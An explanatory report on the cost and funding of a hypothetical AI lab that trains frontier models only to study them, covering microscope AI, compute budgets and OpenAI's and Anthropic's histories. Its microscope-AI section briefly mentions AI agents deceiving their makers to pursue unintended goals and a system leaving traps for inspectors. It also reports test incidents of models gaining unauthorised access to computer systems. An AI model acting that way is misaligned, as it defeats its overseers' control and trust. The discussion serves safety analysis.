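# Could an AI lab afford to train frontier models only to study them?

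## What is a study-only AI lab, and why would anyone want one?

A study-only AI lab is an organisation that trains or obtains AI models only to examine them, and never sells them, releases them or puts them to work. Its only output would be what its researchers learned from examining the models. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Nobody has yet run such a lab on frontier models, which are models about as capable as the best available at the time. The companies that build frontier models plan to recover the cost by selling the use of them.

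The proposal makes sense only because the people who build a modern AI model do not know most of what it has learned.

### How a model learns things its builders don't know

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model starts as an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Text is converted to numbers, each layer multiplies and adds, and the model outputs a prediction. At first the predictions are worthless. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a stretch of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

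According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, this first stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This computing capacity, and loosely its cost, is usually called compute. Developers then refine the model with further training, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Deployment means making the model available to users, either through a product such as a chatbot or by charging other firms to send it requests from their software.

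Nobody writes down what the model should know, or how it should work things out, at any point in this process. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah on this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), saying that the models are "grown more than they are built".

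Trained models can solve problems in strange ways. The survey by Sharkey and colleagues describes a small model that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The model learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves, and the researchers discovered this only after training, by examining the model's internal workings.

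Taking models apart in this way is called interpretability research. Researchers examine a trained model's internal parts to work out how it computes its answers. This is much harder on a large model, which has billions or trillions of parameters and spreads any one idea across many of them, but the reward could be larger too. Sharkey and colleagues argue that an AI that outperforms every tool people have designed for a scientific problem must represent something about the world that people don't yet know. For example, some models predict the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, which no human can do unaided, and whatever they have learned about folding is stored in their parameters.

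### Microscope AI

The best-known plan for extracting such knowledge from a model, and using the model for nothing else, is called microscope AI. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The post is Hubinger's interpretation of the thinking of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah commented that the post was pretty accurate, gave much of the credit to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and said that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI".

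The plan has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict a large body of data. Nobody trains it to carry out tasks.
2. Inspect the trained model with interpretability tools.
3. Extract what it has learned in a form that people can understand, such as a concept, a rule or a link between cause and effect.
4. Let people use that knowledge to decide what to do. (Hubinger leaves room for automating this last step, which a strict study-only lab would presumably not.)

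Olah's example is Google Translate. Most people want its translations, but a microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge the system must contain in order to translate, and they could ignore the translations. A microscope also differs from what safety researchers call an oracle, an AI that people question and whose answers they use, because nobody relies on a microscope's answers.

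The reason to want a study-only lab is safety. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal. Training might give an agent a goal its makers never intended, and a capable agent might deceive them to pursue it. A model that never acts cannot pursue a harmful goal in the world, even if training gave it one. Hubinger has since written, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), that most current language models seem to him pretty well aligned, meaning roughly that they behave as people would want, but that he remains very worried about future ones. On that view, the argument for never letting a model act applies mainly to models stronger than today's, which are also likely to be more expensive.

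Commenters under the 2019 post found several weaknesses in the safety argument. Steven Byrnes doubted that training itself was certain to be safe. He had half-joked elsewhere about training a model in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and digging up the computer to inspect it, and he noted that even then an ambitious system could leave traps on its hard drive for whoever came to look. A model that can predict what a skilled planner will do next probably has to do some planning itself, so the line between models that only predict and models that plan may not be clear. Keeping a model off the market also doesn't prevent it from acting. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discussed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. A study-only lab would therefore need serious containment as well as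 a promise not to sell its models.

Olah agreed in the 2019 post that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with agents, which is the post's most important point for the question of money. His hopes for interpretability were mostly in other uses, such as checking models for faults before release. Microscopes improve human understanding, which is valuable to someone making a few large decisions, such as which disease mechanism to pursue, but does little for someone who needs ten thousand invoices processed. Much of what customers pay for is closer to processing invoices. Hubinger thought microscopes might remain viable for a while if the leading group of AI developers were far enough ahead of everyone else to move slowly.

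### How well the microscope works

The survey by Sharkey and colleagues has a short, hopeful section on microscope AI. Standard statistical methods rely on what researchers already believe, usually assume straight-line relationships, and work poorly on huge mixed datasets. Neural networks do not have those limits, so a readable network could show people patterns they would not have thought to look for.

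Researchers have already learned new things by studying trained models. One group extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and taught them to top grandmasters. Another examined an image model and found previously unknown features in the shapes of immune cells that predict which proteins a cell makes. A third trained a model on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions and used it to show how defendants' faces sway those decisions.

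These results are real, but they fall short of what a study-only frontier lab would need. All three used specialised networks far smaller than a frontier model, so they don't show that anyone needs to build one. AlphaZero learned by acting, though only inside a game, so the chess work doesn't follow the first step of the plan. The survey also lists a project in which a language model turned psychology articles into a map of causes and effects, but the researchers were using the model's output, which is ordinary use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) again argues for passing knowledge from superhuman models back to people, and its example is also chess.

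Go is a less encouraging case. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, noted that strong Go programs had been freely available for some time and had changed how people play. Players had learned by watching the programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by studying the programs' internals, though he could not tell whether anyone had seriously tried. This is a problem for a study-only lab, because the players learned from programs that were running, and the lab would have committed not to run its models.

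Researchers may currently see only a small part of what a model contains. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million "features", internal patterns that match recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more, in which case the 30 million are at most about 3% of the total. The tools are also hard to use. According to Sharkey and colleagues, most scientists have no access to microscope AI because it takes skill in machine learning and interpretability, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a discovery.

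Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced the change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey (2026) announced it at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey's main reason is that present-day safety work, such as catching and explaining bad behaviour in current models, needs the team now. This is more a judgment about urgency than a finding that the older goal was hopeless. Recent evidence makes that goal look more achievable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons, the small units inside a network, are easier to describe and predict than most of the field had assumed. Their co-author Cammarata, who named microscope AI, now works at the interpretability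 company Goodfire.

A study-only lab may not need to understand a whole model to learn something useful from it. The chess researchers taught people something from AlphaZero without first explaining everything in it. But the lab would need to find the valuable parts of a model at a reasonable cost, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible for a frontier model.

### Three labs that look alike

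Discussions of the idea tend to run together three kinds of lab, all of which keep their models off the market.

A study-only lab inspects its models and does nothing else with them. An internal-use lab also sells no access to its models, but its staff use them and the company supports itself with the results, which might be better software, trading profits or faster research. A pre-product lab sells nothing yet but plans to. One example is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised money from investors without having a product on sale.

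These labs can be hard to tell apart from outside, but they offer funders different things. The pre-product lab offers investors a share of future sales, and the internal-use lab offers its owner the work the model does. The study-only lab offers only its discoveries. Nobody has tried a study-only lab at the frontier, so most of the evidence about whether one could get funding has to come from the other two. That evidence will tend to make funding look easier to get than it would be, because investors who back a company that plans to sell one day may not back one that has promised never to.

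Companies that do sell their models also commonly use models internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the leading companies have in-house systems more capable than any available to the public.

The line between study and internal use is a bit blurry. Researchers can't learn much from a model's parameters alone, so they feed it text and watch which parts respond, which is inference. Amodei describes using an AI system to label the features his company finds, because there are too many for people to label. A lab that had its own model label its own features would be putting it to work, if only on one narrow task. It is probably sensible to call this study if people end up with an understanding they can check for themselves, and internal use if the lab ends up relying on the model's answers.

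### How labs normally pay for their models

A new lab needs compute before it has anything to show, so it first raises money from investors. They buy equity, meaning part-ownership, and the price they pay implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation. If they pay $1 billion for a tenth of the lab, its valuation is $10 billion. The lab spends the money on chips, data and staff, and trains a model.

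Then it sells access to that model. People and firms pay monthly subscriptions for a chatbot, and software companies pay according to how much text the model reads and writes. Every answer adds to the lab's inference costs. The cost of training doesn't depend on the number of customers, so each customer who pays more than their answers cost helps cover it.

Sales bring in cash and show the next investors that people want the product. The lab raises more money, usually at a higher valuation if things are going well, and trains a bigger model. It has to keep raising money because its costs grow so quickly. Developing a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a model that brought in twice its cost would still not pay for a successor one year later.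 So even a lab with plenty of customers goes back to its investors, who keep paying because they expect the customers to keep coming.

A study-only lab would go through the first half of this cycle and choose to skip the second. It would have to pay to train each model without any revenue from subscriptions or usage. Who would fund that, and for how many models in a row?

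## How much money would it need each year?

The yearly bill of a study-only lab has five parts:

*yearly cost = final training runs + experiments + compute for studying the result + staff + overhead*

The final training run is the long computation that produces the finished model. Experiments are all the computing a lab does before and around that run: small trial models, tests of new ideas, generating text to train on, and large models that turn out badly and are never released. Compute for study covers running the finished model on a lot of text, recording what happens inside it and analysing the recordings. Staff costs are salaries and benefits, plus equity if the lab offers any. Overhead is everything else, such as offices, data, lawyers and the security a lab needs if it thinks its model might be dangerous.

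When people say a model cost $100 million to train, they usually mean only the final run, which is a small part of the total cost.

### What one training run costs

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders have to estimate it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) uses company statements or credible press reports to work out how many chips a developer used and for how long. A lab that buys chips can use them again for its next model, so only part of their price should count toward the cost of the run.

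Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $30,000, including its share of the server, and is useful for three years. Each hour of its life then costs about $1.14. A run that uses 20,000 of these chips nonstop for 90 days takes 43 million chip-hours, which cost about $49 million. Cottier and colleagues add 23% for the network that connects the chips, which would bring the total to about $61 million, and then add electricity.

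They also priced the chips at cloud rental rates and got costs about twice as high on average. They expected this to overestimate what the big developers pay, because most of them own their chips or have private rental deals. A new study-only lab would start with neither, so the higher figure may be closer to its cost.

When the number of chips is unknown, it's possible to start from the amount of arithmetic instead. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula:

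*cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour*

The reference chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, but in real training it reaches perhaps 15% to 35% of that. It rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million. Across the full ranges, the cost runs from $120 million to about $560 million, so it is uncertain by a factor of nearly five even when the number of operations is known exactly.

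Costs have risen fast by any of these methods. Epoch AI, the research group behind both studies, estimated costs for 45 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to chart the record cost of a training run over time. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. That works out to a doubling each year, slower than Epoch's 2.4 or the 3.5 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The three estimates cover different years and models, and all are rough.

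Cottier and colleagues also looked at the full cost of developing some models, including experiments and research staff. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total with equity included and 19% to 33% without it. Computing hardware was the largest item, and energy was only 2% to 7%.

### Most research compute goes on experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of this, or about $500 million, went to final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, generated data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

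They also checked two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in case this was peculiar to one company in one year. Both had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Going by these three companies, a lab's research compute costs somewhere between four and ten times as much as its final runs.

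There is a decent argument that a study-only lab would need fewer experiments than a leading lab. Much of a leading lab's experimenting goes into finding out which ideas work at scale, and a follower can learn that from publications, rumours and the behaviour of finished models. A model built only for study also only has to predict, so the lab could skip much of the later training that turns a predictor into a helpful product.

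The evidence for the follower's discount is thin, though, because it comes from only three companies. MiniMax fits the argument, since it spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did. But Denain and Wu note that its share falls to about 12% if they leave out Hailuo, a family of models whose cost they had to guess. Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax may also have saved money in a way that a safety-minded lab would find awkward to copy. Anthropic has accused it of harvesting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own models.

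### What the leading labs spend now

Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026 and had to publish its costs. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. It spent more than that in the first six months of 2026, when the total was $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third quarter cost nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year at that pace, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

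*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's first-half compute bill went to serving customers. If everything else counts as research, Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on research compute in those six months. If the same split held in the third quarter, it was spending about $27 billion a year on research compute by then.

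OpenAI is of a similar size. Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to capefearadvisors' newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Nearly half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

### What the lab saves by having no customers

Epoch AI has broken down the costs of three companies that do have customers. The figures in the Anthropic column come from press reports that predate the company's filing. All figures are in millions of dollars.

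| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with everything else) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

A study-only lab would avoid the costs in the inference line, which made up 28% of total costs at Anthropic, 12% at MiniMax and 3% at Z.ai. It would also need no sales team, customer support or advertising, but Epoch couldn't separate those costs from the rest of the last two lines. It would still have to pay for researchers, experiments, final training runs and security.

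A lab that stopped selling access to its models might cut its costs by a third, or perhaps somewhat more, but it would lose all its revenue. On Epoch's figures, Anthropic would have saved $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and given up $4.5 billion in revenue.

The Anthropic column probably understates spending on things other than compute. Its two compute lines add up to $6.8 billion, reasonably close to the $7.33 billion in the filing. Its total is further below the implied costs. Kanchwala gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which imply costs of over $12 billion. Part of the gap may be pay in shares, which some measures of profit leave out.

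### What it costs to study the model

This cost is the hardest to estimate because nobody has read a frontier model thoroughly, but the steps are clear enough to allow a guess.

First the researchers run text through the finished model and record its internal activity. Training on a word takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, because training also sends the error back through all the layers. Running a tenth of the training text through the model would therefore take about 3% of the arithmetic in the final training run. It would cost more than 3% as much money, because chips generally work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train one.

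Next they typically train a second, simpler network on the recordings, to sort the activity into recognisable features. They may have to do this separately for many layers. Then they have to have the features labelled, which costs more the more features there are. If there are a billion or more, as Amodei guessed, finishing the job could take thirty times as much work as Anthropic had done, or more if the remaining features are rarer and harder to find.

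The budgets below assume that studying a model takes as much compute as its final training run. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. A lab looking for one kind of knowledge, say about proteins, might need far less, while a lab trying to read everything the model has learned could use almost unlimited compute.

### Three budgets

The following chapters test each source of money against three assumed yearly budgets: $0.3 billion, $3 billion and $30 billion. Each budget is ten times the one before, to cover the plausible range.

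Here is the middle one, line by line:

| Line | Cost | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.3 billion | 18% of the money for runs and experiments, inside the range Denain and Wu found |
| Experiments | $1.4 billion | the remaining 82% |
| Compute for study | $0.3 billion | assumed equal to the final runs |
| Staff | $0.7 billion | 23% of the total, inside the range Cottier and colleagues found without equity |
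| Overhead | $0.3 billion | a tenth of the total |

Compute would cost $2 billion a year, enough to rent about 114,000 chips around the clock at $2 per chip-hour. The final run would use 70,000 of them for three months. The $700 million staff budget would pay for 700 people at an average cost of $1 million each, or 350 people at $2 million each.

If the lab divided the same $1.7 billion between experiments and final runs in OpenAI's proportions, only about $160 million would go to final runs. In MiniMax's proportions, about $380 million would. Either amount could pay for a large run, but probably not one of the biggest, because Poleg's figure of hundreds of millions is the cost to a company that owns its chips, and this lab would pay more to rent them.

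Every item in the small budget is a tenth of this, including about $30 million for the final training run. The closest real companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, both spend more. MiniMax spent $314 million in nine months, and Z.ai spent nearly the same in six. A lab spending $0.3 billion a year could train a respectable model, but one well behind the frontier.

A budget of $3 billion is a bit low to call "near the frontier". The $2 billion of it that goes to compute is about half of what Epoch thinks Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025, and perhaps a thirteenth of Anthropic's spending rate in late 2026.

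The large budget has $20 billion for compute, compared with about $27 billion for Anthropic. A lab with that much money could consider building its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the up-front cost spread over five years, that is about $8.5 billion a year, so $20 billion could cover two of them, with about $3 billion left over. But the two would cost $76 billion up front, which would be hard to borrow with no revenue to repay it.

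Chips seem to be available for a newcomer to rent. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by another Epoch AI estimate, and the top developers together probably used under half. The price is less certain. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic blamed a fall in its margins in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. A lab with no income would struggle to sign the long contracts that lower the price.

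### How quickly a fixed budget falls behind

All these figures are for one year. Suppose a lab matched the leaders' spending today and its funder then gave it the same sum every year. The table shows the lab's spending as a share of the leaders' after one, two and three years, at three rates of growth in the leaders' spending. The first rate is Epoch's older figure for growth in the cost of a final training run, and the other two are its current estimates of how fast compute spending is growing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

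| Leaders' spending grows each year by | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 42% | 17% | 7% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 times | 25% | 6% | 2% |

At Anthropic's growth rate, a lab that can keep pace today on a fixed budget of $30 billion would fall as far behind in about twenty months as a $3 billion lab is now. Better chips would let it buy more computing with the same money each year, but they would do the same for the leaders, so the gap would not narrow.

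To keep up, a lab has to increase its budget. A lab that began at $3 billion and tripled its spending each year would need $9 billion in its second year and $27 billion in its third, for a total of $39 billion over the three years.

These growth rates can't last forever, and there are already some signs of strain. In June 2026 Epoch expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. But in August, in a case study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, so a funder would be taking a real risk by planning on a slowdown.

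A study-only lab might not have to keep up with the newest models. A company that sells access loses customers when a better model appears, but a model used only for research still contains the same knowledge. The lab could train one model and study it for three years. On the middle budget, skipping the training runs and experiments in the second and third years would reduce spending to $1.3 billion in each of those years. The three years would then cost $5.6 billion, compared with $9 billion for training every year. The lab might save more by letting some of its training staff go, but it would then have to hire them back.

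Training a model only every third year could defeat the lab's purpose. If the models worth keeping unreleased for study are those stronger than today's, as Hubinger's worries suggest, the lab would spend much of its time studying a model weaker than those several companies already sell.

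## Why did AI labs founded for safety start selling access to their models?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about where AI was heading, and neither lab had a product at first. OpenAI spent its first years as a non-profit living on donations. Anthropic trained a model in 2022 and kept it off the market. Both now sell access to their models on an enormous scale, and OpenAI says it had no other way to pay for its research. If that is right, a study-only lab would also have trouble paying for its research, because it would face many of the same bills.

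Most of what follows comes from the companies' own accounts. OpenAI wrote its two fullest histories in 2024, one to answer a lawsuit and the other to justify a change in its legal structure. The sums of money and the old emails are probably more reliable than the explanations of motive.

### OpenAI runs out of donations

In May 2015 the investor Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost definitely not, and that in that case it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through the two men's later court case.

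OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit with the stated goal of advancing AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk emailed them to say they should announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its reply to his lawsuit, and added that he gave less than $45 million.

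The non-profit raised $137 million in cash, about a seventh of the announced sum, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). The post also lists computing gifts and discounts of at least $50 million each from the cloud businesses of Microsoft and Google, and $1.8 million from Amazon. Cash and computing together came to about $240 million.

In 2017 the founders were building a program to play the video game Dota and found that it needed far more compute than they had expected. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote in July that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year. He still thought building AGI could take less than $10 billion in hardware, according to emails that OpenAI released. The founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, more than any of them thought a non-profit could raise.

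By OpenAI's account, Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company, but the talks broke down over who would control it. He wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and he withheld his funding while they argued. Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries. Musk left in February 2018, and that December he told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

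In March 2019 OpenAI set up a new company, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit's control. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed cap, and anything above it would go to the non-profit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after the investment had returned $1 billion, so some people thought it was a limit in name only. As a further protection, only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

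OpenAI still had no plan to sell anything soon. When it announced the new company, OpenAI (2019) said it could build the most value by working on new technologies, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. Investors put in more than $100 million on those terms, and Microsoft added $1 billion the same year.

That arrangement lasted about a year. OpenAI says that by 2020 it could not raise more money without showing that its technology could earn revenue before AGI arrived, so it built its first product. ChatGPT followed in 2022. In four or five years, OpenAI had gone from relying on donations to having investors but no product, and then to selling products like an ordinary company.

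### Anthropic holds a model back, then sells it

Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 the company had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

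That stretch of less than a year is the closest either company came to running a study-only lab. But Anthropic seems to have held Claude back to avoid pushing the public frontier forward, and that reason no longer applied once other companies had done so. A study-only lab would keep its model unreleased no matter what its competitors released.

Anthropic's sales grew slowly at first and then extremely fast. Its annualized revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025, as Nolan (2026) reported from the company's prospectus in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. For the first time, its operations brought in more cash than they used. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, but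 the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of short-term compute and partly because of $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in the largest initial public offering on record. About $79 billion of that, before fees, went to Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at the end of the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion.

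The biggest share sale in history would cover about a year of Anthropic's spending commitments. The company has signed deals that require it to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure in the next twelve months, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*.

### The argument, step by step

Anthropic's essay argues at length that safety researchers need frontier models, and OpenAI's posts make the case about money. Put together, the argument for selling has four steps:

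1. Safety research needs frontier models.
2. Frontier models need a great deal of compute.
3. Compute on that scale needs more capital than donors will give.
4. Investors will keep supplying the capital only if the lab has revenue.

Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic adds in a footnote that buying access to another company's model isn't enough, because interpretability and retraining experiments require the model itself. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, lists a shortage of compute and a botched training run among the things that could stop the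 company's safety work.

But the same documents suggest that a good deal of useful work doesn't need a frontier model. Anthropic says it deliberately trains bad traits such as deception into small models that are too weak to do harm, and that it does not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. Amodei has written that academics can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. A study-only lab built to extract knowledge that no human has would need a frontier model, since the strongest models are most likely to have that knowledge. However, the argument is for access to a frontier model's internals, which a lab might get without training the model itself.

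**Do frontier models need so much compute?** The evidence on this question is the strongest of the four. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Later results have supported the general idea.

In 2015, OpenAI's founders planned to raise $100 million. By 2019 they thought building AGI would take something like $10 billion. OpenAI's costs in 2025 alone were more than three times that, and Anthropic has now committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the spending is for serving customers. But the cost of staying at the frontier depends largely on how much the biggest spenders spend, and they can earn the money back from customers. A lab that only studied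 its models would have to keep up without that revenue.

OpenAI's donors gave about $240 million in cash and computing over several years, which wouldn't cover one year of the smallest reference budget, $0.3 billion. In October 2019, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) compared this with the charity United Way, which says it raises $4.6 billion a year. The middle reference budget, $3 billion, is about two-thirds of that.

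Still, this was one attempt at fundraising, before ChatGPT made the technology famous. Much of the shortfall came from a single donor who left after a fight over control. The episode shows that it is risky for a lab to depend on one rich person's pledge, but it is weaker evidence of how much donors would give today.

Whether a lab needs revenue to raise capital is the step that matters most for a study-only lab, and the two histories differ somewhat on it. OpenAI raised at least $1.1 billion before it had a product, enough to pay for the smallest budget for more than three years, so investors will sometimes fund a lab that sells nothing. But OpenAI's investors bought a claim on future profits of up to 100 times their money, and within about a year new money depended on signs that those profits would come. A study-only lab could not offer investors a claim on future profits.

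Customers paid for most of Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calculates from the company's prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money since 2021. From January 2025 to September 2026, its costs were very roughly $47 billion and its revenue was about $38 billion.

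If Anthropic had kept Claude off the market all that time, and having no users had cut its costs by a third, it would have needed about $31 billion from other sources. Investors might have provided some of that because of its research, but the money they did invest went to a company whose sales were multiplying.

Neither company ever asked anyone to fund a lab that would only study its models. OpenAI asked its donors for enough money to build AGI before Google did, which is a far larger and more open-ended request than three years of funding to train and study one model. Their histories are good evidence that a lab trying to win the race to AGI will end up selling access to its models, but weaker evidence about a lab content to be behind, because neither company tested whether anyone would fund one.

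### Reasons that have nothing to do with money

Both companies also give reasons for selling that would apply even if they didn't need the money. They might have sold access anyway, so their histories are weaker evidence that costs force a lab to sell.

One reason is that people outside the lab use a model in ways its builders didn't foresee. OpenAI says building its first product taught it how much real-world safety differed from what it had expected. Another reason is that making useful products available is part of the labs' mission. By the end of 2024, more than 300 million people a week were using ChatGPT, most of them for free.

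A third reason is influence over everyone else. Anthropic argues that doing safety research isn't enough, and that someone also has to build an organisation that can quickly put the latest findings into real systems. Amodei compares AI progress to a bus that nobody can stop but that people can steer. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that highly value being able to explain a decision, and told competitors who didn't like that to invest more in interpretability themselves. This only works if a lab competes for customers, because a rival has no commercial reason to copy a lab that isn't taking business from it.

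A study-only lab would give up nearly all of this. It would learn little about how people misuse a model and would put no competitive pressure on anyone. It could still warn people of danger, however. Anthropic's essay describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and says the company's job would then be to gather evidence of this and sound the alarm. A lab with no customers might be more believable in that role, since it would have no sales to lose by warning people and no product to promote by exaggerating how powerful its models were.

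### Did they have to need so much money?

Critics of both companies argue that selling speeds up the race that the founders said they feared, and that the need for money was partly their own choice. OpenAI's 2019 announcement gives some support to the second claim, since the company said there that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". A lab has to spend on Google's scale if it wants to build AGI before Google, but if it only wants to understand what models have learned, it can choose to spend less and study weaker models. The last three steps of the argument apply much less to a lab that doesn't insist on being at the frontier.

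Andy Matuschak, a researcher, published notes on Anthropic's essay and found it unpersuasive because it hardly touches on incentives. He wrote that founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself would all face strong incentives to go faster, and that a company that says it will resist them needs to explain how. He also saw no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs.

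Even if the money was necessary, raising it in the name of safety doesn't mean that safety researchers get to use it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team with Sutskever, resigned in 2024 and accused the company of breaking a promise to give the team 20% of its compute. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and that people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) reports both remarks, which come from one side of a bitter dispute. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic along similar lines, reading its prospectus as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals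 if it doesn't.

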